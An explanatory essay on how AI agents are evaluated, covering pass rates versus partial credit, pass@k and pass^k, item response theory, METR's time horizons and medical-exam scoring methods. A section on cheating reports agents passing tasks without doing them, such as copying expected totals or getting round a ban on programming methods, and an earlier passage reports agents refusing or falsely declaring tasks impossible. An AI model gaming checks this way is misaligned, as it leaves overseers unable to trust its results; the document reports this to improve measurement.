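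Two models from 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, each completed 23% of the tasks, but their checkpoint scores were 0.59 and 0.49. On the harder tasks, each completed 8%, with checkpoint scores of 0.46 and 0.35. The gap in checkpoint scores was widest on tasks that required writing code for an optimisation problem, where Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.64 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.41. It was narrowest on tasks that required extracting information from large amounts of data.

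The two measures can also rank models differently. Gemini 3 Flash completed 35% of the tasks and MiniMax-M2.5 completed 27%, but MiniMax-M2.5 had the slightly higher checkpoint score, 0.65 against 0.63. On these figures, a company that wants finished work would choose Gemini 3 Flash, while one with staff to complete the unfinished tasks would have little reason to prefer either.

### What a failed attempt contains

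Graded scores show how far an agent got, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out why it stopped there, which neither step counts nor pass rates can show. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts from agents built on nine models, attempting 71 cybersecurity exercises. That works out at ten attempts per agent at each exercise.

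Some of the failures had little to do with skill. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Another triggered the model provider's filter for forbidden requests in 30% of its attempts. Several agents gave up on difficult exercises, and in around 30% of their messages they said the task was impossible with the information provided. The institute had told the agents to use a tool on every turn, but two did so less than half the time.

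A pass-or-fail score records the same zero whether an agent refuses, can't work the tools or runs into a bug in the test, although these call for different responses. A refusal may mean that the developer's safety training is working, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the skill, and people who get round the training can use whatever skill the model has. If an agent can't work the tools, a better harness might raise its score a good deal. If the test has a bug, the attempt provides no evidence about the agent.

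The evaluator also has to decide how to score attempts that broke down for technical reasons. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on business procedures, counts them as failures, even when the connection to the model failed. This is sensible for a customer who wants to know how often the whole system works, but less so for measuring what the model can do. The evaluator can only tell how much this choice affects the score by counting the breakdowns separately.

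### The case for pass or fail

Many evaluators have good reasons for preferring pass or fail to partial credit. The simplest is that a partial repair may be worthless. The finance department can't use totals that are 2% too high, however tidy the code behind them. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that robots had high graded scores but low rates of complete success on tasks such as putting food away. It explains that skills which work separately don't necessarily work in sequence, because each operation changes the state of the objects that the next one has to handle.

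This is a good reason to report the pass rate, and for unsupervised work the pass rate should probably come first. Partial credit is worth reporting too. An engineer may be able to finish a partial repair, and knowing that this year's model completes most of the job is useful to someone who wants to predict whether next year's will complete all of it.

Easy steps are a more awkward problem, because they can inflate the score of an agent that has little of the relevant skill. If opening a log file earns a tenth of the marks, every agent that can open a file will score at least 10%. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 4% of the tasks in Trainee-Bench. Its checkpoint score rose from 0.09 in scenarios with two tasks to 0.15 in scenarios with six, even though more tasks ought to make the work harder. Fu and colleagues explain that more tasks gave it more chances to find an easy checkpoint.

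An evaluator can measure how much credit the easy steps earn by scoring an agent that does almost nothing, or only the obvious first moves, and treating its score as the bottom of the scale. She can also give harder milestones more weight, but people may dispute the weights. Publishing the share of attempts that reached each milestone avoids that dispute, because readers can see whether the agent earned its marks by opening the file or by finding the duplicates.

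An agent can also lose marks on milestones when it takes a route that nobody foresaw, such as replacing the loading program. It loses fewer if the milestones describe the state of the pipeline ("each sale appears once in the table") and not how the agent reached it. Any attempt that meets the full success criterion should also get full marks for extent, whatever stages it skipped.

Some evaluators deliberately score how an agent does a task. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tests agents that turn graphic designs into working web pages, and its criteria include whether the agent inspected the design before writing code. Gupta and Chandwani argue that a pass-or-fail test of the result is too coarse for company work, because a page can run without errors and still break the rules of the design system. Their case is convincing where the client cares about the procedure or where a bad procedure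 causes problems later. Elsewhere, such criteria merely reward agents for working the way the experts do.

Finally, graders agree more easily on pass or fail than on partial credit. Two engineers can settle whether the totals match, but one may give the code three marks out of five and the other four. *LH-Bench* suggests that clear criteria can reduce such disagreement. Three language models judged the same 92 attempts, using criteria tied to a five-point scale. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 with criteria written by a language model and 0.60 with criteria written by experts. The improvement is real, but agreement was still only moderate. The result shows only that the language models agreed with one another, which is easier than judging correctly, and one of the paper's two authors works for a company in the industry.

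Pass-or-fail results can also hide disagreement about where to set the passing line, which somebody has to choose whenever the quality being judged is a matter of degree. *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each attempt between 0 and 1 and passes it if it reaches 0.75. The researchers used these scores to check how moving the line changed the ranking of the models, which they could not have done with only passes and failures. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the ranking changed little. At 0.90, its correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.74, which means that about one pair of models in eight changed places, if there are no ties.

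In practice, evaluators can answer most of these objections by recording the graded results and publishing the pass rate with them. They can always convert graded scores to passes and failures later, but they can't recover graded scores from a record of only passes and failures.

### Success once and success every time

So far each attempt has had its own score. When an agent makes several attempts at the same task, the evaluator must also decide how to combine them, and two figures have become common:

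- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.

If an agent's attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. With a single attempt, both equal the pass rate. With more attempts, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

Two models can have the same average pass rate of 50% on a set of tasks but differ in consistency. The first might always solve the same half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while the second solves each task on half of its attempts.

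| | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Running each task once would show no difference between these models. The first is reliable on the tasks it can do, so a company could identify those tasks and give it only those. The second can do every task, but not reliably, so someone would have to check each result.

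Real models show both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents three attempts at each data-analysis problem and sorts the problems by the kind of decision they call for. On the problems labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 and pass^3, so it solved each problem either all three times or never. On 48 problems labelled "go", GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once but only 31% every time. Its reliability also varied with the type of problem, so a single consistency figure for a model may not mean much. The gap can be wider for coding agents. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), their pass^3 scores were a third to a half of their pass@3 scores.

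Nobody knows the true probability of success, so evaluators have to estimate these figures from a limited number of attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the usual method. If an agent made *N* attempts and *c* of them succeeded, the evaluator considers every possible choice of *k* attempts from the *N*. Her estimate of pass@k is the share of these choices that contain at least one success, and her estimate of pass^k is the share that contain nothing else. In symbols, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*:

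pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

For the agent that made four sound repairs in ten attempts at the pipeline, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts. Of these, 100 contain at least one sound repair, so its pass@3 is 100/120, or 83%. Only 4 contain three sound repairs, so its pass^3 is 4/120, or 3%.

These estimates become very unstable when *k* is close to *N*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight trials out of ten. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, and the paper concludes that eight users in a row would have only that chance of a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but with ten trials on one task it jumps from 2.2% for eight successes to 20% for nine and 100% for ten.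 An evaluator needs far more than ten trials, or many tasks to average over, to estimate pass^8 well. *One Success Isn't Reliability* used 507 tasks with 20 trials each, but many evaluations run far fewer trials. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, researchers too often report a pass rate from a single run of each task, and too rarely say how many runs they used.

### Misuse and dependable work

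Someone who wants to use a model to do harm may need to succeed only once, so pass@k is usually the better guide to misuse risk. If a model can carry out a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will see no success about 90% of the time, but a person who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an agent with no observed successes may still be able to succeed, and that the usual formula for the margin of error misleadingly gives zero in such a case. Even an agent that succeeds 26% of the time will fail every attempt in about one in twenty tests of ten attempts each.

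The number of attempts to allow for depends on the misuse. Repeated attempts help only if the person can tell a success from a failure and can fail without serious consequences. Someone writing a program can run it to check whether it works, but someone breaking into a guarded network may be caught at the first mistake, so the success rate on a single attempt would be more relevant there. The AI Security Institute's 32-step network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts on it require only more computing time. Pass@k describes the model as it is now and, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* points out, sets no limit on how well the model could do after further training, so a determined person could achieve more than it indicates.

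For work that has to go right every time, pass^k is more useful, with *k* set to the number of jobs in a row that must succeed. An agent that runs the pipeline correctly on 95% of nights has a 21% chance of getting through thirty nights without a fault. But if a reliable check catches the failures and a second attempt does no harm, the company can run the agent again, and pass@k becomes relevant too. A check on the totals would catch the missed duplicates but not the crude fix that deletes identical rows, because that fix gives the right totals at first.

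Neither figure separates skill from luck. An agent that picks at random from four possible fixes on each attempt, one of which works, has a pass@8 of 90%. This hardly matters for misuse, since a lucky success can do as much damage as a skilled one.

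## Placing results on a scale of difficulty

An average score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose one agent repairs 90% of easy pipeline faults and 20% of hard ones, while a second repairs 70% and 40%. On a test with three easy faults for every hard one, the first agent leads 72.5% to 62.5%. With three hard faults for every easy one, it trails 37.5% to 47.5%.

Evaluators also keep replacing their tests with harder ones as new models come to pass nearly everything. They can't compare 60% on the new test with 60% on the old one unless they put tasks and agents on a common scale, where harder tasks and the agents that can do them rank higher.

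### Ability and difficulty

Exam designers have long had the same problem, and many of them address it with item response theory. The theory treats ability as latent, which means examiners cannot observe it directly and instead infer it from results on many tasks of differing difficulty. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues, 2025), a study of psychological questionnaires, sets out the main versions of the theory.

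The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*:

P(pass) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. One extra unit of ability raises its chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%.

Some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination *a* for each task:

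P(pass) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

An agent one unit above the task's difficulty passes 88% of the time if *a* is 2, but only 62% of the time if *a* is 0.5. A task whose faulty tests reject many good repairs will probably have a low *a*, because able agents fail it nearly as often as weak ones. A three-parameter version also allows for guessing, since even the weakest agent will pass a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions.

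To estimate these numbers, an evaluator collects the passes and failures of many agents on many tasks and finds the values that make those results most probable. A task's estimated difficulty therefore depends on the agents that attempted it. If none of them passed, the evaluator can tell that the task is hard for them, but not how hard.

Fumiko Samejima's graded response model extends the theory to scores with more than two levels. Each level *k* above zero has its own threshold *b*ₖ:

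P(score at least *k*) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₖ))

For the broken pipeline, level 1 could mean that the agent repaired the dates and level 2 that it also removed the duplicates. If *a* is 1, the thresholds are −1 and 1, and the agent's ability is 0, it reaches at least level 1 with probability σ(1), or 73%, and level 2 with probability σ(−1), or 27%. Subtraction gives the chance of each score: 27% for 0, 46% for 1 and 27% for 2. For an agent with an ability of 1, the chances of those scores would be 12%, 38% and 50%.

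The thresholds come from the data, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide that repairing the dates is worth half marks. She also learns more from each attempt. Angelelli and colleagues give a formula for the information a score provides about ability. In this example, the three-level score provides about one and a half times as much as a record of complete repairs alone. For a weak agent with an ability of −2, which completes the whole repair less than 5% of the time, it provides more than four times as much, so the evaluator needs roughly a quarter as many attempts for the same precision. That gain depends on the assumption that both repairs depend on the same ability. If finding duplicates is a separate skill, a good score for dates is little evidence of it.

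### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses a scale that borrows from item response theory but bases each task's difficulty on how long skilled people take to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in this human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. It is not how long the model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

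Kwa and colleagues first timed people on most of their 170 tasks, which take anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes about three seconds, while making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The people were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. People already familiar with the code would have been faster. The researchers set the length of a task at the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

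The estimates of task length leave out failed attempts, partly because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to something more profitable. This probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since people failed more than half of their attempts at many of them.

Agents then attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks produced continuous scores, such as the speed of a program, and the researchers converted these to pass or fail at a human-level threshold. On most of these tasks, an agent passed if it reached the same target score that people had worked towards. On seven research tasks without a target, it had to match the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the task.

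The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. The fitting procedure chooses *h* and β to match the model's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

The formula has the same shape as the two-parameter model, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. But the difficulties are measured on people, so the evaluator can compute one AI model's horizon without results from any other. The formula also has a slope for each AI model, where the two-parameter model has a discrimination for each task.

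Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The 12-minute figure gives σ(β ln 5) = 0.8. Since σ(ln 4) is also 0.8, β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. The model's chance of success on a four-hour task is then σ(0.86 × ln(60/240)), or about 23%.

That 23% is an average over four-hour tasks, and the chance of success on most individual tasks may be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

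This method scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, but *h* can take any value. Pass-or-fail data can therefore yield a graded measure if the tasks vary enough in difficulty. The horizon measures how difficult tasks can get before the model stops being reliable. It doesn't measure how much of a task the model completes in an attempt, or how well.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated results from the continuous scores instead of converting them to pass or fail. This raised the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about an hour to nearly two hours. They think this version makes better use of the eight-hour research tasks but overstates what recent models can do, because averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a person half the time. An evaluator who uses partial credit therefore has to explain how half marks compare with a full success.

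### How firm the horizons are

The method's main weakness is a shortage of long tasks. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the others. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

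Outside critics had already pointed out this shortage. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, so passing one or two more could noticeably change the result. The task descriptions were also public, and many of the tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers train their models on anyway. A rising horizon might therefore reflect training on similar work and be weaker evidence of skill at other work.

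METR largely accepts the point about precision. One of the paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that the long-run trend mattered more than any single figure. To address the worry about public tasks, METR recalculated the horizons using only tasks whose text and solutions it had kept private. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that fall came from five public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at this kind of optimisation. Even if METR is right, five of more than 200 tasks accounted for about 40% of the model's horizon.

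The time horizon was meant to make results less dependent on the mix of tasks, but it only partly does so. When METR enlarged the suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the changes came from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs. Tasks of the same length also differ a good deal in difficulty for models. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and found that with each additional kind, the average success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below what task length predicted.

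The results also depend on the fitted curve, especially for the strongest models. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope much shallower, which stretches the curve out at the long end. Removing those failures made the slope steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

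Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Both horizons come from the same *h* and β, so a model that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

The choice of curve probably doesn't produce the steady exponential growth in METR's chart, though critics have also suspected that it does. Any sensible curve puts the halfway point between the tasks a model usually passes and those it usually fails. For Opus 4.6, the model whose result depends most on the curve, METR's alternative curves gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. That difference is small compared with the growth since 2019, when GPT-2 was released with a horizon of two seconds.

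METR's own correction in March 2026 was similar in size. Its fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Errors in the task lengths could matter more. METR estimates that the time one person takes often differs from a task's true length by a factor of two or three. It also estimates that allowing for such errors might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

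A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't apply to other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and it estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR has also found that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

### Cheating

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task. In the pipeline task, it might find the file of expected totals and copy them into the finance department's table. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people review the flagged attempts before METR settles the scores.

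In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that models sometimes cheated in one research task by getting round a ban on certain programming methods, but this made no meaningful difference to their figures. By June 2026, however, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The last two figures are also far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its tasks reliable.

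None of the obvious rules for scoring a cheating attempt is satisfactory. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may understate the agent's skill, since an agent that copies the totals might have been able to repair the pipeline. Discarding it will overstate the agent's skill if the agent cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range is more informative than any one of the three figures. A better measurement would require tasks on which cheating doesn't work, or new attempts after the evaluator has closed the loophole.

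### Scales built from models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses models' results instead of human working times. It applies item response theory to scores from many benchmarks, so models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. This makes it broader than METR's horizon, and it doesn't require paying professionals to spend eight hours on a task. But a new benchmark can't be placed on the scale until models have attempted it, and one that every model fails can't be placed precisely.

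Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to remove that dependence in *Artificiality's First Exam*. In the test, a model must continue a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", whose rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A small language model, used as a fixed reference, determines each item's difficulty before any tested model is given the item.

The procedure looks for a hint that leads the reference model to the right continuation. A hint costs more bits the less probable the reference model finds it, given the sequence so far. The difficulty is the lowest total found for

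bits in the hint + log₂(tokens the reference model uses)

If the reference model gives a hint a probability of 1 in 1,024, the hint counts for 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the model then uses 4,096 tokens to work out the continuation, that adds 12 bits, for a total of 22. The score includes both because someone searching systematically for the rule would have to try improbable hints as well as probable ones and give each one time to run. Each extra bit doubles the size of that search.

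Every item also needs a single defensible answer. The sequence *a, b, b, c, c* has two. The next letter is *c* if the rule is to write the *n*th letter *n* times, and *d* if the rule is to write *a* once and every later letter twice. The two rules are about equally simple, so the item is left out of the test.

With a reference model of 14 billion parameters, 51 of 151 candidate items survived all the checks. Twelve language models attempted them, and each had to give the next five terms correctly. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities, measured as the difficulty at which each succeeded half the time, correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch index for the ten models in both. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a fitted success rate that dropped below a third at 190 bits. The hardest item was at 380 bits, so the test still has room for stronger models, although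 it has few items in that range.

These results support the claim that difficulty can be estimated in advance, at least for sequences, but they give less support to the particular formula. The number of bits in the hint alone, without the term for tokens, had almost the same correlation with success (−0.78). That number is also an upper limit, because a hint with fewer bits may exist that the search didn't find. The test also doesn't cover tasks like debugging, in which an agent has to act and see what happens.

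### "Twice as able"

Scores that only put agents in order are enough to rank them. An evaluator who wants to say that one agent is twice as able as another needs a scale with a meaningful zero and a reason to think that twice the score means twice the ability.

| Scale | Source of the difficulties | What twice the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | None; it depends on the mix of tasks | Twice as many passes on that mix |
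| Item response theory, including the Epoch index | Results of the models tested | Nothing, because the zero is arbitrary |
| METR's time horizon | Working time of skilled people | The same success rate on tasks twice as long, if the slopes are equal |
| Hernández-Orallo's bits | Search by a reference model | The size of the search, squared |

In item response theory, the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would change all the ratios between scores but none of the predictions. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and, in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), gives GPT-6 Astra 167, but this doesn't make GPT-6 Astra 11% more able. Differences mean more than ratios because a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of passing a particular task by the same amount wherever the agent started, though this holds only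 if the logistic curve is right.

Hours do have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice another. In the earlier example, doubling the horizon from one hour to two would raise the chance of success on a four-hour task from 23% to about 36%, if the slope stayed the same. METR warns that doubling the horizon would not double the amount of work a company could automate. The agent might need help half as often, but it would probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to sort out.

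Hernández-Orallo claims that bits form a ratio scale. They have a zero, which corresponds to a sequence that the reference model continues without a hint and in a single token. But the ratios depend on the reference model. With the one used above, success fell to a third at 190 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and at 94 bits, about half as many, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With a different reference model of the same size, the figures were 178 and 125. Claude Haiku 4.5 was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the first scale and behind it on the second, so the ranking of models of similar strength may also depend on the reference model.

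### Stating a theory of capability

Each of these scales rests on an assumption about what capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should state that assumption openly, as a theory of capability. An average score also relies on such a theory, which they identify as classical test theory. It treats the observed score as a true score plus random error, and every question as equally informative. Item response theory instead treats capability as a latent quantity that some questions measure better than others.

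The choice between a one-parameter and a two-parameter model can change a ranking. Suppose two agents attempt the same three tasks, two with a discrimination of 0.5 and one with a discrimination of 2. The first agent passes only the two weakly discriminating tasks, and the second passes only the third. The first agent has the higher average, 67% against 33%. The one-parameter model would also rank it first, because that model gives every task the same discrimination. The two-parameter model ranks agents by the sum of the discriminations of the tasks they passed, which is 1 for the first agent and 2 for the second, so the second agent has the higher estimated ability.

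Jo and Wilson compared the two theories on seven openly available models and eight language tasks. The rankings were generally consistent. Item response theory separated some models that the averages did not. It also gave one model different ability estimates on two tasks where its accuracy was the same, because one task had harder questions. The theories can therefore describe the same results differently, but the experiment doesn't show that they often disagree about which model is better.

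Cognitive diagnostic models describe an agent by the separate skills it has mastered rather than by a single ability. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction. The models allow for an agent making a slip despite having the skills, or guessing correctly without them. They would suit the pipeline, where an agent may be excellent at tracing date errors and very poor at finding duplicates. But someone must decide beforehand which skills each task needs, and a wrong list would give misleading results.

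All these theories come from the study of people, and they treat mistakes as random once ability is accounted for. Jo and Wilson argue that this is a poor assumption for language models, whose answers shift systematically with the wording of a question, the surrounding text and the settings used to generate a reply. Benchmarks usually word each question only one way, and the same few people often write all the questions. If their style suits a model, adding more questions in that style won't correct the resulting error. Jo and Wilson therefore used several wordings of each question, though nobody can list every wording that real users would choose.

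Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record what a higher score means, whether the tasks involve separate skills, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. One objection is that developers need quick, simple benchmarks to guide their work and can tolerate some vagueness about what the scores mean. Another is that a benchmark should mainly predict what happens in use, whatever it measures. Jo and Wilson accept both purposes, but reply that people often reuse benchmark scores to make broader claims about progress or safety, and that those claims need explicit assumptions.

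The reply is persuasive for published comparisons but less so for a developer checking whether yesterday's change broke something. METR already provides much of what the card asks for. It defines difficulty as human working time, publishes its formula and tests other curves. Its results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the card should also state how cheating is scored, because the choice of rule changed that model's time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

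## Judging work that written criteria do not capture

A program can check whether the finance department's totals are right, but it can't easily check whether a senior engineer would want to keep the repair behind them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives documentation as another example, because ordinary prose is hard to test automatically. An evaluator needs somebody's judgement to score qualities like these, and then has to find out how far to trust it. Medical schools have studied this problem for decades, because their examiners have to decide whether a student handles patients well.

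### Checklists and overall ratings

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through a series of stations. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes a typical examination as having about ten stations of five to ten minutes each. Every candidate gets the same task at a given station, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient, and an examiner often marks the performance on a standard checklist. Using more stations makes the result more repeatable.

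The article also describes how a candidate can collect many of the checklist's marks, miss something essential and still pass. Checklists can also underrate experienced doctors, who may suspect the right diagnosis early, ask a few pointed questions and skip the rest of the routine. If each routine question earns a mark, they will score below a careful student. The best-known statement of this criticism is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999). The usual alternative is a global rating, in which the examiner scores the whole performance on a short scale, for example from "unsatisfactory" to "excellent".

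In the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skill (OSATS), residents, who are doctors in specialist training, perform parts of operations, and surgeons score them on a checklist for that operation and on a global rating scale. In *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997), 20 residents took the examination twice, once on live animals and once on simulations. Both times, only the global ratings distinguished residents at different levels of training.

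The checklists could easily have missed a real difference because the sample was only 20 residents. Reznick, Regehr and colleagues (1997) tested 48 residents at eight stations in *Testing technical skill via an innovative "bench station" examination* and found a clear effect of training on both the checklist score and the global rating. The global rating was slightly more consistent across stations, with a reliability of 0.85 against 0.78 for the checklist, where 1 is perfect.

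Wood and Pugh point out that the case against checklists in OSCEs came mainly from two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations at which internal medicine residents in their first four years of training received both checklist scores and ratings. Only one station had ratings that rose with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This is good evidence that checklists can track progress during training, but weaker evidence about experts, because residents may not yet know which steps they can safely skip.

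The form of the checklist also matters. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* studied 45 physicians performing ultrasound examinations of the heart. Both methods distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. According to the paper, this may be because its items were scored on five-point scales instead of the usual yes or no. Some criticisms of checklists may therefore apply to yes-or-no items rather than to checklists in general.

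A checklist doesn't guarantee that examiners agree. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, eight raters rescored videos of 22 residents using a checklist. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.30 on whether residents had done things correctly and 0.39 on whether they had done them in time. Even when a performance is split into items, someone still has to judge whether each item was done well enough.

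Agreement between the two methods varies widely. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the global rating across all 144 residents. In *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, Khan and Khan (2025) found correlations between about 0.6 and 0.93 among 93 medical students at 20 stations. The lowest came from a station where the average mark was 98%, which left little variation to correlate. But at nearly every station a single examiner gave both scores, so the checklist may have influenced the rating and inflated the correlations.

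Khan and Khan suggest using checklists to settle most decisions and global ratings for borderline candidates. An evaluator of AI agents could do something similar. A checklist suits requirements that every good repair must meet, such as correct totals. A global rating is more useful for choices an experienced engineer makes differently from one repair to the next.

### Choosing the better of two

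A global rating depends on how strict the examiner is. Two engineers may rank a set of repairs in the same order, yet one may call the best repair "good" and the other "excellent". In comparative judgement, each judge sees two pieces of work and decides only which is better. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* explains that differences in severity then do not affect the result.

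*Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) traces comparative judgement to Louis Thurstone, who assumed in 1927 that people judge more consistently when they compare things than when they rate them one at a time. For example, people's estimates of an object's weight vary, but they agree about which of two objects is heavier.

A statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, each piece of work has a score *v*, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends on the gap between their scores:

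P(A beats B) = e^(*v*_A − *v*_B) / (1 + e^(*v*_A − *v*_B))

The Bradley-Terry model has the same form as the Rasch model, with a rival piece of work in place of the task. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one and usually gives similar results.

Suppose engineers compare three repairs to the pipeline, judging each pair 15 times. They prefer A to B 10 times, B to C 10 times, and A to C 12 times. A's odds against B are 10 to 5, or 2 to 1, so the gap between their scores is ln 2, or 0.69. B has the same lead over C. If B's score is set at 0, the scale is:

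| Repair | Score | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| B | 0 | – | 67% |
| C | −0.69 | 33% | – |

The gap between A and C is 1.39, which the formula converts to 80%, or 12 choices out of 15, matching the engineers' choices. Real choices rarely fit this neatly, so a computer finds the scores that make the whole set of choices most probable.

Judges needn't compare every pair, because the scores for A and C follow from their results against B. A hundred repairs form 4,950 pairs, but a common guideline, given by Jones and Davies, is ten comparisons for each piece of work, or 1,000 in all. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) examined 101 sets of comparisons from several disciplines and found that ten is generally enough. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019), which covers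 49 assessments, found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per performance, while 0.90 takes 26 to 37.

In comparative judgement, the judges' instructions can be as short as "the better writing?", and judges usually need no training. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) recommends the method especially for performances whose quality is hard to describe in a mark scheme. A senior engineer who dislikes a clumsy fix on sight can choose the other one, using what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, and nobody has to turn that knowledge into a rubric first. Experts value different things, so evaluators normally use several judges, and the scale reflects their combined view.

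The drawback is that the scores don't show a trainee what to change. She could learn from a checklist that she forgot to examine one chamber of the heart, but not from a score of −0.69.

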